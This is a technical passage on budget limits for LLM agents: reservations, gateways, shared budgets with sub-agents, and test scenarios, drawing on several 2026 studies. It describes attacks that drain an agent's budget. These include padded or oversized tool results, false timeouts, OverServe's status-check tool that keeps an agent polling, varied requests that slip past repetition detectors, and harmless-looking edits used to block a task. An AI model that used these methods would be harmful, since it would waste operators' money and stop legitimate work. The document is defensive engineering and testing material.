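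Khan reproduced the race with Claude Haiku 4.5. Three parallel calls shared a limit of 60 units (one unit is a thousandth of a cent), and each call cost 23 units. Without a lock, all three calls went ahead in each of 30 trials, spending a total of 69 units per trial. When the program used a lock and reserved 31 units per call, it sent only one call and stayed within the limit every time.

Khan's program is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or spends it twice. This protects against a programmer forgetting the lock, but it doesn't improve code that is already correct. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter that checked the budget before each call also stayed within the limit in all 30 runs.

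### How much to reserve

A reservation for a model call has to cover

input tokens × input price + output cap × output price

For a call to Opus 5.5 with 20,000 input tokens and an output cap of 4,000, the host should reserve $0.18. The input costs $0.10 if the host pays the higher price to store it in the cache, and the output costs up to $0.08 at $20 per million tokens.

Khan's default method estimates the number of input tokens from the length of the text and adds a safety margin, so it reserves four to six times the actual cost of a call. At six times, an agent whose calls cost five cents each can't make another call once less than 30 cents remains in its budget. Using the provider's token counter brought reservations close to the actual cost but added roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

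The calculation also assumes that the provider enforces the output cap. According to Khan, the cap may not cover the hidden reasoning that some models produce and providers bill for, so the host should also set the provider's separate limit on reasoning. Settlement relies on the provider's usage report. When Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the limit. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded it, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the actual bill after every three calls cut those figures to 593 sessions and an average of 23%.

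### One grant for each subtask

Reserving money for each call does not settle how large a task's initial budget should be or how to handle requests for more. Chen, Lyu and colleagues address both questions with the system they present in *Bounded Autonomy* (November 2026).

The host starts with a plan of subtasks that the agent can't change. For our snapshot agent, these might be inspecting the record, comparing row counts and promoting the snapshot. Each subtask has a list of permitted tools and a completion test that the agent can't see. The host runs this test on the company's own data and ignores any claim of progress from the agent or a tool. It opens the next subtask only when the earlier ones have passed.

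The host then gives the new subtask a single grant of tokens:

1.02 × max(Y, q)

where q is the most that the first model call could use, and Y is an estimate of what a subtask needs, based on earlier runs without attacks. Y has to allow for reservations as well as spending. Suppose a subtask makes two calls that could use 20,000 tokens each but actually use 12,000 and 8,000. It spends 20,000 in total but needs a grant of 32,000, because after spending 12,000 it must still reserve 20,000 for the second call.

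The host records the grant under the subtask's identity. Retrying the work, restarting the agent or renaming either doesn't produce another grant. If the host doesn't have enough budget left for the full grant, it stops the ordinary work instead of silently granting less.

Every model and tool call passes through a gateway, a part of the host that the agent can't bypass. The gateway handles each call in four steps:

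1. **Reserve:** It works out the most tokens the call could use and sets them aside from the grant. A tool call that uses no model tokens counts against separate limits on calls, time and result size.
2. **Dispatch:** It records that it is about to send the call, then sends it. If the outcome becomes unclear, the reservation stays in place and the gateway doesn't blindly send the call again.
3. **Settle:** It charges the actual usage, even if the call failed, and returns the rest to the grant.
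4. **Release:** It checks the result and any side effects before passing the result to the agent.

The last step lets the host keep a suspicious result out of the history after spending budget on it, so later calls don't spend budget on it again.

At the start of the task, the host also puts 10% of the total token budget into a recovery pool. If a subtask uses up its grant, keeps repeating an error or fails temporarily, the host may try to rescue it with tokens from this pool. The host first checks which actions took effect, then gives the agent a new history built from verified facts. It can make at most three such attempts across the whole task. Unused tokens return to the pool, but nothing else can add to it, so an attacker can't get more tokens by causing repeated interruptions.

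### What the grants achieved

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 customer-service and similar tasks from τ²-bench, using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent followed the same plan of subtasks but had no grants, gateway or recovery pool. Without an attack, the system made little difference. The Qwen agents completed 76% of tasks with or without the system, using about 180,000 tokens per task. The DeepSeek agent completed 86% with it and 83% without it.

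The table shows the results for Qwen at the highest strength of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without the system | Tokens with it | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four extra messages of 128 KiB | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The system worked best against the single huge result, where it cut token use by 77%. It saved only 5% against false timeouts, but that attack was mild. It stopped after four errors, while the retry loops in Fu and colleagues' tests ran for 100 rounds. None of the attacks adapted to the budget, so the results don't show how well the system would withstand an attacker who knew the size of each grant.

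The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can control tool results, documents and error messages, but not the host, the gateway or the data the host uses to test completion. The provider must also enforce output caps and report usage correctly. If an attacker could write to the sales database, the host could accept an incomplete subtask as finished.

The operator also has to know in advance what the work involves. Chen and colleagues estimated grants from 354 training tasks, with a separate estimate for each model and type of work. Planning this way is realistic for refunds and flight changes, but an open-ended research task may have no obvious list of subtasks and no test for when each is complete.

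### Calls with an unknown outcome

A reservation is easy to settle when the call returns a bill. If the host crashes after sending the call, it may have no record of whether the call ran or what it cost. Returning the reserved money to the budget could then let the task spend it twice, and repeating the call could duplicate a payment.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that records each outside action and reserves any limited permission before sending it. If the runtime restarts and finds an action with no confirmed result, it leaves the status as "unknown" and doesn't repeat the action. It can ask the outside service for a receipt, if the service supports this, and can mark the task as needing attention.

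In Zhang's design, the budget is one of several conditions that an action must meet. The agent also needs permission for the specific resource, the action has to fall within the limits of the task, and a policy or a person has to allow it. An agent therefore can't make a $50 payment just because it has $50 left, and a manager's approval doesn't let it spend when the budget is empty.

For a model call, the host has the simpler option of charging the whole reservation, which is at least as much as the call could have cost, and correcting the amount when the provider's bill arrives. This wastes some of the budget but keeps the task within its limit.

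### Budgets shared with sub-agents

Unknown outcomes are more dangerous when an agent delegates work to other agents. The sub-agents' budgets must not add up to more than the parent's. Ye and Tan enforce this rule, and their agents never broke it in 50 research tasks. They also recommend reserving 10% to 15% of the budget for coordination and surprises, and returning any unused budget to a common pool.

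Zhu and Wang showed in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (October 2026) that the rule isn't enough. Suppose a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and gives one each to sub-agents A and B.

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back its unused payment.
4. The coordinator gives that payment to B, which makes it.
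5. A's original payment goes through.

The agents made three payments when they had permission for two. The budgets added up correctly at every step, but a timeout was wrongly treated as proof that no payment had gone through.

Like ToolFence, the permission monitor described earlier, Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps the money for A's payment reserved while the outcome is unknown. The money becomes available again only after the payment service proves that the payment didn't happen and that the service will no longer accept the request. If nobody can establish the outcome, the system can permanently write off the money.

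Each sub-agent exclusively owns its share of the budget, so it can keep spending that share if it loses contact with the coordinator. Two disconnected agents can't safely share one remaining payment, since neither can find out whether the other has used it. When two branches of work meet, for example at a shared reviewer, the protocol checks where their money came from. If both branches refer to the same $10, the reviewer has $10 to spend, not $20.

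Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol keeps spending within the budget if every payment passes through a trusted gateway and the records survive a crash. They also checked small cases exhaustively and crashed two test processes at chosen moments. The tests detected a deliberately faulty version that returned money after a timeout. Zhu and Wang did not test the protocol with commercial models or in a production system.

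### Draining a budget on purpose

A hard budget limits the bill, but it also lets an attacker stop legitimate work by using the budget up. If a hostile row-count tool takes the snapshot agent's last twelve calls, the host refuses the promotion even though it is legitimate. Kelly and colleagues had the same concern about usage limits on cloud functions. An attacker who wants to stop the work rather than run up the bill may prefer a victim with a strict budget.

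Chen and colleagues' experiments give this objection some support. When they removed the recovery pool, the Qwen agent completed only 21% to 31% of tasks, depending on the attack. With the pool, it completed 55% to 64%, against 76% with no attack. Under the strongest attack with extra messages, the budget saved tokens, but the agent completed only 43% of tasks even with the pool, compared with 57% without a budget.

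Keeping money reserved for every call whose outcome is unknown creates another way to drain a budget. An attacker who can suppress replies can leave reservations unresolved until no money is available for other calls, even if the reserved money is never spent.

A host can give separate allowances to different tools, callers and subtasks. The snapshot agent could have three calls for row counts and two that only the promotion may use. A hostile row-count tool could then waste at most three calls. This protects work that doesn't depend on the hostile tool, but the promotion still needs a row count, so the host also needs another way to get one.

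Separate allowances use money less efficiently than a shared pool. In another version of Khan's race test, the program split the 60 units into three shares of 20. Each call needed a reservation of 31, so none could start, although the full budget would have covered two calls made one after the other. A shared pool avoids this, but it lets one agent take most of the money. When four sub-agents shared a five-cent pool in a different test, they made 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls because the pool served requests in the order they arrived. An allowance for each caller also fails if an attacker can easily open more accounts.

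The host can also finish the work that relies only on the company's own systems before it calls outside tools or reads text from strangers. Where the order can't change, it could reserve the cost of the essential last step at the start. This design suggestion follows from how reservations work, but these studies provide no experimental support for it. Reserving the money also makes it unavailable to an honest task that needs an extra check.

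When the budget runs out, the host can pause the task and ask a person to approve more. Ye and Tan leave rules for human approval to future work, but the earlier cases suggest some. The host should write the request from its own records, because an agent in a retry loop may mistakenly report that it is nearly finished. The request should show how much of the budget each tool has used, what the task has achieved and how much more it needs. An approval should add a fixed amount once, for that task only.

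An attacker may try to exploit this too, by triggering so many requests that people approve them without reading. Each task therefore needs a separate limit on the number of these requests, and the host should close any task that reaches the limit.

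## How to test whether a budget holds

A tester can check most of a budget without paying for model calls. The test uses the real host, a stand-in for the model provider and a stand-in tool server. Both stand-ins return replies the tester has chosen and log every request they receive. The tester should judge the host by these logs, because a host that miscounts its spending will also misreport it.

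Suppose our snapshot agent may make 20 tool calls and spend $1.00. The table gives seven scenarios to run in order.

| Scenario | Set-up | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call too many | The script makes 20 calls and proposes another | Host refuses the 21st before sending it | Tool server logs 21 calls |
| Parallel calls for the last unit | One call remains and 32 start at once | Host sends one and refuses 31 | Tool server logs two or more, or none |
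| Fresh allowance | The budget is empty, and the script retries, restarts or starts a sub-agent | Host refuses every call | Any call goes through |
| Oversized result | The tool returns far more text than the host accepts | Host cuts or rejects the result | The next model input contains all of it |
| Unknown outcome | The tool server acts but withholds its reply | The reserved amount stays unavailable | The balance recovers after a timeout |
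| Slow growth | Every call stays just within its own limits | A limit on the whole task stops it | Spending passes $1.00 |
| Long honest task | The work needs most of the budget | Host lets it finish | Host stops it early |

### At the limit

In the first scenario, the tester should also confirm that the host allows the 20th call. A spending limit needs the same pair of tests. If the host must reserve $0.18 for a model call, it should send the call when $0.18 is left and refuse it when $0.17 is left. A host that only adds up costs after each response will send the call in both cases.

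Each resource needs its own test. *Concordat* (2026) describes agent software with separate limits on tokens, tool calls and dollars. Version 0.0.3 ignored an exhausted dollar budget. A tester who used up only the tokens could have missed this bug, which the developers fixed in the next version.

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, October 2026) reports a useful test for parallel calls. Its gateway gives each approved action an allowance that can be used only once. For each of 82 allowances, He and Yu had 32 or 128 clients try to claim it at the same time. Of the 6,560 attempts, 82 succeeded, one for each allowance. This tested only the shared record of allowances, so they also sent 32 duplicate calls through the whole gateway to a simulated target. One call took effect, and the gateway refused the other 31.

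Everything ran on one computer, and the store that held the allowances never crashed or lost its connections. If a company runs several copies of its host, it should send the competing calls to different copies, since each might keep its own count. Calls that start together can also miss the gap between checking the balance and reducing it. Pausing each call inside that gap, as in a barrier test, keeps the test from depending on lucky timing.

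The tester should then repeat the parallel test with enough money for every call. In Khan's race test, no call could start with a share of 20 units, but all three went ahead with shares of 33. Without the second run, the tester could mistake a budget that is too small to use for one that works well.

### Ways to get a fresh allowance

In the third scenario, the script starts with an empty budget and tries to get a new one. It can resend a call under a new identifier, restart the agent, open a new session, start a sub-agent, or restore a checkpoint saved before the budget ran out. Each attempt should lead to the same empty budget.

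For a budget to hold, the host has to attach it to something the agent can't replace. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents may read, counts every sub-agent's use against one record for the original task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) ties the budget to the owner's credentials, which sub-agents share with their parent.

Counting by agent identity gives weaker protection. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, simulated a system that blocks an agent after refusing three of its high-risk requests. With 1,000 identities, an attacker could make 3,000 such requests before the system blocked them all.

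Transfers also need testing while some budget remains. The runtime in *L3M* (2026) does not let a parent lend a sub-agent more than the parent has left, so a tester can request one unit more than the remaining budget. Negative amounts are worth trying as well, because version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* accepted them. A parent with 10 units that transferred −5 would have ended up with 15.

### Large results and missing replies

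To check how a host handles an oversized result, the tester should inspect the next request it sends to the stand-in provider. If the host reports cutting the result but the request contains the full text, the limit has failed. The tester should also note which component stopped the task. In live tests by Zhang and colleagues, two of 25 attacked sessions ended because the provider rejected a request as too large before the host's own limits took effect. The same host might have been unprotected with a provider that accepts larger requests.

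To test how the gateway handles an unknown outcome, He and Yu had the simulated target make a change and then return an error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and refused a second attempt, even under a new request identifier. A tester should also let a delayed request finish after the timeout. In Zhu and Wang's example, such a late completion turned two permitted payments into three.

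A crash can also leave the outcome unknown. He and Yu list five points where their gateway could crash and leave an incomplete record, such as after contacting the target but before seeing a result. They didn't test those crashes. A tester can stop the host at each point and restart it, then check that the reserved money is still unavailable and that the tool server has received no second request.

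### Slow growth and varied calls

In the sixth scenario, no single call breaks a limit. Each result might be slightly shorter than the host allows, or the results might start small and grow. The calls should also vary slightly, because a detector that looks for repetition can miss calls that are nearly identical.

Fernandez tested a system that gives a request a higher risk score if the agent has made the same request before. Of ten identical requests, the system sent the first three for human review, refused the next three and blocked the last four. When the name of the requested resource changed slightly each time, it sent all ten for review. Human review still prevented automatic execution, but the system did not detect the repetition. The host therefore has to cap the total number of calls and total spending, however different the calls look.

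### What to record

The tester should record four measures for each scenario. The first is the overrun, which is the cost of the calls in the stand-in provider's log minus the budget. The largest overrun matters more than the average, which can hide one very expensive call.

After a refusal, the tester should count the agent's attempted calls separately from the calls the host let through. A refused attempt can still cost money, because the host may pass the refusal to the model and pay for another response. Once the money has run out, the provider's log should show no further model calls. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes penalizing persistence while some budget remains. Each recent request, even a refused one, increases the amount deducted from the budget for the next one, and this effect fades with time.

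"Tasks wrongly stopped" is the share of honest tasks that the host ended before they were complete. The tester should count wrong answers separately, since an agent can finish within its budget and still give a wrong answer.

The last measure is whether the host's ledger agrees with what happened and with the provider's bill. Zhu and Wang require that the amounts available, in transit, reserved, uncertain, spent and written off always add up to the original budget. That sum is easy to check after every step, but it balanced throughout their three-payment example, so the tester also has to match each real payment with exactly one reservation.

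Checking the bill requires some calls to a real provider. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) calculates the expected cost of a call as

(input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Providers that charge extra to store text in the cache need another term for that.

The totals in the ledger and the bill can agree even if the bill is wrong. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bill can count one genuine receipt twice and leave out another. The tester should therefore check the bill against the ledger call by call. This still won't expose a provider that misreports the number of tokens in a call. *Token Inflation* (2026) examined three methods of auditing token bills and concluded that existing audits can't guarantee accuracy, because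 the provider controls the evidence.

### Four limits on recorded attacks

Zhang and colleagues used several of these measures to evaluate the defence in *Persistent Billable State*. Under this defence, the host checks four limits before each new model call. The researchers tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and the table gives the moderate ones.

| Limit | The host stops the task when |
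|---|---|
| Prompt size | Input exceeds 20,000 tokens in one turn or 50,000 in the session |
| Growth | Input grows by more than 10,000 tokens in one turn, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the first input |
| Tool calls | The agent exceeds five tool-using turns in a row, three calls in one turn or 15 calls in total |
| Spending | The session's cost at list prices exceeds $0.10 |

They then replayed recordings of multi-turn attacks. Without calling a model, a program read the token and call counts from each recording and calculated when the limits would have stopped the session. The limits contained all 41 recurring attacks under each of the three settings, for a total of 123 replays.

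An attack counted as contained if the limits stopped it, even if it had already overspent. The spending limit checks the cost only after each call. In one replay, an attack that passed the agent between tools cost 12.8 cents before the host stopped it. That would be a failure in the first scenario, and reserving budget before each call would have prevented it.

The growth limit acted first in 40 of the 41 attacks. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from a test with one recording of each of the six attack types, the cost before the host stopped the attack rose by a factor of 4.2 to 14.7 for five of them. Removing any one of the other limits changed nothing. The recordings therefore provided good evidence for the growth limit but little evidence about the other three.

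To fill this gap, they constructed seven sequences of token and call counts, most designed to avoid the growth limit. In one, the input grew by 9,999 tokens a turn, just below the growth limit of 10,000. The prompt-size limit stopped it on the third turn, at a cost of 10.3 cents. Together, the sequences triggered all four limits, and none cost more than 10.5 cents.

A simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens, stopped all six attack types and none of 1,050 harmless sessions. However, it acted later, after attacks had run up an average of 26.1% of their cost, compared with 5.1% for a refined version of the growth limit. A company that wants one rule it can easily explain might accept the later cutoff.

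### What a replay cannot show

A recording contains what the attacker did in one session. If the limits stop that session on turn two of a replay, the recording doesn't show what the attacker would have tried next. A real attacker could return less text, switch to another tool or wait for a new session.

The seven constructed sequences are a partial answer, since the researchers wrote them with full knowledge of the limits. But they are only lists of counts, so they can't show whether a real agent would keep following the attacker's requests. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the 9,999-token strategy in ten live sessions with two providers. The limits stopped every session on its second turn, although five had a spending limit of only $0.006. These sessions also tested a fixed strategy, while an attacker learning the limits would change strategy after each failure.

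A per-session limit also lets an attacker spend just under $0.10 in each of many sessions. Across 10,000 sessions a day, that comes to almost $1,000. This is far less than the same number of unprotected sessions would cost under attack, but about seven times the cost of harmless ones. The host needs a daily limit for each tool or caller to catch this extra spending.

An attacker may also want the host to stop the task. A replay counts every stopped session as a success for the defence, even if the user's work was lost. A tester can check for this attack by giving a live agent a real task, letting a hostile tool try to trigger the limits, and recording whether the task still finishes.

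A better test of adaptation would give the attacker a fixed number of attempts and let it see the result of each one before trying again. The tester would then report the most expensive session and the total cost. If the attacker never gets past a limit, the usual bound for zero failures does not apply, because it assumes independent attempts and here each attempt can build on the last.

### Long tasks that must finish

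The moderate growth limit wrongly flagged only two of 1,050 harmless sessions. Both began with a very short prompt, which made ordinary growth look large. But the harmless sessions averaged about three turns, so they could hardly test a limit of five tool-using turns in a row.

When Zhang and colleagues tried 60 workflows of 8 to 12 steps, the moderate settings stopped every one at the sixth turn. Our snapshot agent, which makes nine tool calls in a row, would have been stopped there too if it made one call per turn. A tester who had used only the short sessions would have approved settings that prevent longer workflows from finishing.

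They then changed the limit on consecutive calls so that it depended on how fast the history was growing. The new limit no longer stopped any of the 60 workflows and still contained all 41 recorded attacks. The spending limit stopped seven workflows, so 53 finished. A loop of very short replies might get past the new limit on consecutive calls for a while, which is another reason to keep a cap on total calls.

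The next experiment tied the spending limit to progress. The host divided each task into ten milestones and checked them itself, ignoring any claim of progress from the model or a tool. The limit started at $0.10, then rose to $0.13 after seven verified milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, which left money for the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues ran 24 workflows with Mistral Small 4 under this policy and again under a fixed limit of $0.10. They switched off the other three limits to isolate the effect of spending.

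| Result | Fixed limit | Limit tied to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks stopped early by the spending limit | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average cost per task | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |

The progress policy changed two things at once by checking milestones and allowing up to 60% more money. Average costs were so close to 10 cents that a few extra cents could decide whether a task finished. A third set of runs with a fixed limit of $0.16 would show how many more tasks finish with the extra money alone. Verified progress is meant to prevent a hostile tool from unlocking the extra money by keeping the agent busy, but this experiment didn't test that.

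The order of the runs also mattered. Under the fixed limit, the agent completed 4 of 12 tasks when that run came first and 9 when it came second, probably because the provider's cache made the second run cheaper. Under the progress policy, it completed 11 in either position. The policy's advantage was smaller on another provider, where the agent completed 9 of 12 tasks under the policy and 7 in a replay of the same actions under the fixed limit.

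### Safeguards in public server code

Zhang and colleagues also searched the code of public MCP servers and transports, the software that carries MCP messages. They collected the code up to 30 March 2026 and found 3,830 repositories with suitable files in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript or Go. They used a program to search for wording associated with four kinds of safeguard: limits on tokens or context, rates, turns or tool calls, and spending.

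Only 71 repositories, or 1.9%, showed any of these safeguards. Of those, 67 had one of the four kinds, and the remaining 4 had two or three.

The researchers checked 20 of the positive results and 20 of the negative ones by hand, and the program was right about all 40. But with only 20 negatives checked, by the usual bound up to 14% of the negative results could still be wrong. That is about 520 repositories, far more than the 71 the scan found. The researchers then examined another 80 negative results, including 60 that contained related words, and changed none of the classifications. Hundreds of missed safeguards are therefore less likely, but still possible.

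Three of those 80 had general rate limits, which the researchers did not count. The scan could therefore list a server as having no safeguard even if it limited its callers' request rate, as MCP requires.

A search of a server's code can also miss limits set elsewhere, such as in a gateway, a cloud account, a private configuration file or an imported library. Limits on model tokens and spending belong in the host, so their absence from a server's repository doesn't show that the agents using it are unprotected. The search can also overstate protection, because finding a limit in the code doesn't show that it works or that anyone has switched it on. It also gives a forgotten experiment the same weight as a server with thousands of users.

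Researchers can answer some of these questions by contacting live servers, but they have good reasons not to exhaust other people's systems. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 MCP servers on the public internet and ran no denial-of-service tests against those in production. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) collected 21 error replies from ten live servers, but avoided using up quotas or causing outages. Neither paper can show how a public server behaves when a caller reaches its limit, so a company has to test this on its own copy of the server.

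## When rechecking state uses up the budget

When a commit guard refuses a stale action, the agent usually rereads the record and tries again. The refusal protects the data, but the extra calls count against the task's budget. If the record changes often enough, the agent may never finish, even though the server blocks every unsafe write and the host stays within budget. Separate tests of the server and the host would miss this, because each works correctly.

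Each refusal wastes about one model response, as *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) found for cancelled writes, and refusals can be very frequent when many agents share data. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) tested a server that refuses a write if anything the agent read has since changed, along with two standard databases set up to do the same. Under deliberately heavy contention, about 427,000 of 473,000 attempted writes (90%) failed because of conflicts, but no corrupted write got through, so the result would earn a perfect score on a safety test.

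### A status check that never finishes

An agent can also use up its budget on rechecking even when no server refuses anything. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo et al., 2026) demonstrates this on business software with a built-in agent. Customers pay a fixed subscription, so the software company pays for every extra call.

The attacker is a customer who supplies a tool and a request. The company reviews the tool before adding it to the agent's list. The attacker can see the available tools and try out requests, but can't change the agent, its other tools, the company's systems or the timing of other people's updates.

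In the main example, the customer asks the agent to create a channel in a team chat, post a message, and make sure that the staff directory has finished synchronizing. The attacker's tool reports how many directory updates are still waiting. The number is correct, and the tool contains no loop or instruction to call it again.

OverServe uses a language model to find conditions like this one, which are quickly met on a quiet system but may never be met on a busy one. For each condition, it writes a matching tool and request, has them reviewed separately, and keeps the pairs that add the most calls while still letting the agent complete the original task. The automatic check runs the tool on a system that is receiving no updates, so the tool reports completion almost immediately.

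Yu and colleagues then varied the updates while keeping the request the same. Each row of the table shows median results from three runs with Qwen3.8-27B, which had a limit of 40 turns.

| Directory updates | All calls | Status checks | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | No |
| Ten, then none | 37 | 33 | No |
| Continuous | 40 | 36 | Yes, in every run |
| Tool always reports that updates are waiting | 40 | 36 | Yes, in every run |
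| Continuous, but the tool tracks only the first version it saw | 22 | 18 | No |

When updates were continuous, one arrived every three seconds and the system took four seconds to apply each. The backlog grew by about one update every 12 seconds, and checking could not clear it. Every reply was true and gave the agent a reason to check again. A tool that always reported waiting updates produced the same number of calls, so lying would not have gained the attacker any more.

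The tool and the request also look harmless on their own. With the original request, the agent made four calls and never used the added tool. So reviewing each part separately is not enough, and neither is checking whether a tool's replies are true. The agent was checking current data instead of relying on an old answer, as it should to avoid stale state.

The last row of the table suggests a remedy. If the tool checks only whether the directory has caught up with the version it first detected, it can reach a final answer even while new updates arrive. But that answer applies only to that version, and the tested tool's reply didn't include the version number. An agent could have concluded that the whole directory was up to date, so a real tool should include the version number in its reply.

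These tests used a single task with simulated updates. Given 200 turns instead of 40, Qwen made 200 calls in each of three runs. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped after 26 calls with a tool and request selected for that model. But Sonnet 5 had the largest increase in the study, from 29 to about 2,700 requests to a set of simulated apps. Yu and colleagues report selected tasks, and in several cases the worst run recorded, so the figures are examples of what can happen, not typical results.

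Much of the extra token use came from resending the history. In a 12-run comparison on two tasks, median token use was 8.7 times that of a normal run. Yu and colleagues estimate that it would have been only about 1.6 times as high if the provider had counted repeated input once.

### What agents do after a refusal

A server's refusal message can make wasted retries more or less likely. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 1,839 refusals from ShiftGuard, their test system for commit guards. In each case, a change had made the proposed action unsafe, so no retry could have been right. They gave the same four small models one of four messages and recorded whether each model proposed the action again.

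| Content of the refusal | All four models | Llama-3.2-3B | Other three, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% | 96.5% | 31% |
| Version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% | 86.7% | 5% |
| A required condition has failed, with the current record | 5.2% | 13.3% | 2% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

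The guard would have refused these retries too, so a better message saves calls but doesn't make the data any safer.

The outdated copy caused mistakes most often when an earlier attempt had worked but the copy didn't show it yet. The models then tried again in 81.9% of cases, because the record still seemed to need the change. The rate was 27.2% when someone had changed the data or a permission in the meantime. A host that answers the agent's reread from a cache could cause the same mistake.

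The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Adding the current record to the message prevented most of the retries in three models. It had little effect on Llama-3.2-3B, which changed its behaviour only when the message reported a failed condition. Naming the condition lowered the overall rate by a further 3.6 percentage points, less than the five-point threshold that Zheng and colleagues had set in advance for a meaningful difference. Larger models may need less help, but the experiment didn't include any.

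It also covered only refusals after harmful changes. If the only change to the record is an added audit note, the agent should try again, and a message that discourages all retries would stop a valid task.

gRPC's *Status Codes*, the documentation of a widely used system for calls between programs, separates these cases. The code `ABORTED` tells the client to start again from the read, while `FAILED_PRECONDITION` tells it not to retry until the state has been fixed. A version guard can't choose between them, because it compares only two numbers. The server would have to check the facts behind the action as well. If they all still hold, a predicate guard could simply have allowed the write.

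An owner who keeps a version guard in case the list of facts is incomplete must therefore accept extra calls, and someone else may control how many.

### Stopping a promotion with audit notes

The following scenario is a calculation, not a reported result. Suppose a short version of our snapshot task needs six tool calls, the last of which is the promotion, and the agent may make 20. The server uses a version guard. After each refusal, the agent makes one call to reread the record and another to try the promotion again. With r refusals before it succeeds, the task needs

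6 + 2r calls

Seven refusals use up all 14 spare calls, since 6 + 2 × 7 = 20. The agent makes its eighth attempt with its last call, and if the server refuses that too, the task is over.

Now suppose a colleague can add audit notes to the record but can't change its validation, policy or contents. Each note raises the version number. If the colleague adds one between each read and the attempt that follows, eight notes are enough to stop the promotion. The snapshot remains valid throughout, and no one has written anything false. If the agent takes more than a second between reading and attempting the promotion, a script that adds a note every second would have the same effect, and the colleague wouldn't need to see the agent's calls.

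Under a predicate guard, the notes make no difference and the agent finishes in six calls. To block the promotion, the colleague would have to change one of the facts it depends on, and then the server should refuse it. Denial of service is still possible, but only for people who can change those facts.

Two calls per refusal is an optimistic estimate. A new version number could mean that someone has re-imported the data, so a careful agent might repeat all its checks. If each refusal uses six calls instead of two, the agent reaches its third refusal on call 18, so three notes are enough to leave it with too few calls for another full attempt.

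Input tokens increase faster than the number of calls. With the 2,000-token prompt and 1,000-token results from the earlier example, the colleague's eight short notes would leave the company without its promotion and raise the input from 27,000 tokens to 230,000, about 8.5 times as much.

### Testing the server and host together

The version guard in this scenario would pass a test that counts only unsafe writes, and the host would pass a test that counts only overspending. A joint test also has to check whether the agent completes valid work within its budget.

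The tester can combine the barrier test with the stand-in model from the budget tests. The script makes the same six calls, then rereads and retries after each refusal as long as the host allows. A second program makes the chosen change between each read and the next attempt.

| Change | Server passes if | Host passes if |
|---|---|---|
| None | It promotes the snapshot at the first attempt | It allows all six calls |
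| Audit note before every attempt | It promotes the snapshot at the first attempt | It never allows a 21st call |
| Audit note before the first two attempts only | It promotes the snapshot by the third attempt | It allows the third attempt |
| Validation fails and stays failed | It refuses every attempt and names the failed condition | It stops the retries with calls left over |
| A status check never reports completion | Each reply names the version it refers to | It ends the checks and reports what is unfinished |

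The version guard fails the second trial, as it should. The owner may keep it anyway, but then needs another way to get the task finished. The third trial checks for the opposite mistake, a host that gives up too soon. Two notes in a row can easily come from colleagues doing their normal work.

A server with a predicate guard never refuses the promotion in the second trial, so that trial doesn't show how the host handles repeated refusals. The tester should also run the host against a stand-in server that refuses every attempt. The host should stop at its retry limit, keep any calls it has reserved for other work, and report the promotion as not done.

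For each trial, the tester should record the final state of the snapshot, the number of calls in the server's log, and how many refusals were benign blocks. Another useful measure is how many harmless edits it takes to stop the task. In the scenario, it takes eight with a plain version guard, but no number of notes is enough with a predicate guard.

Testers should then repeat the trials with real models, because the script always retries and a model may not. A model that stops after one refusal uses few calls but leaves the promotion undone. The host will need to set a strict limit for a model that ignores a failed condition.

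### Comparing the remedies

The table compares several remedies in the same scenario, in which the colleague adds an audit note before every attempt when able to. These figures are also calculated, not measured.

| Protection | Calls used | Snapshot promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Version guard | 20 | No |
| Version guard, current record included in each refusal | 20 | No |
| Version guard, at most three attempts | 10 | No |
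| Version guard, record reserved for the agent after the first refusal | 8 | Yes |
| Predicate guard | 6 | Yes |

A more precise guard is the only remedy here that avoids the refusals altogether. Lyu and colleagues found a similar advantage for ATR, which rechecks only the conditions a change affects. A simpler rule made the agent replan after every version change, including all 84,000 changes in the test that left the action safe. ATR didn't require replanning after any of those 84,000, though it relied on conditions its developers had written for the test.

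If the owner doesn't trust the list of conditions yet, moving the audit notes into a separate table may be enough. Adding a note would then leave the snapshot's version at 17, as telemetry does, and the version guard would still catch every change to the snapshot itself. The server can also reread the record, check the facts and retry a conflicting write within a single tool call, as it does with a serializable transaction. The extra attempts then don't count against the agent's allowance, though the server needs its own limit on them.

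If the server returns the current record with each refusal, the agent doesn't need a separate call to reread it, so the 14 spare calls cover 14 refusals instead of seven. This would help in a busy office, but someone with a script can add 15 notes as easily as eight.

A retry limit protects the budget at the expense of the task. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends a maximum number of retries or a maximum total time, along with growing, slightly random pauses between attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance q of running into a harmless edit, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

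1 − q^K

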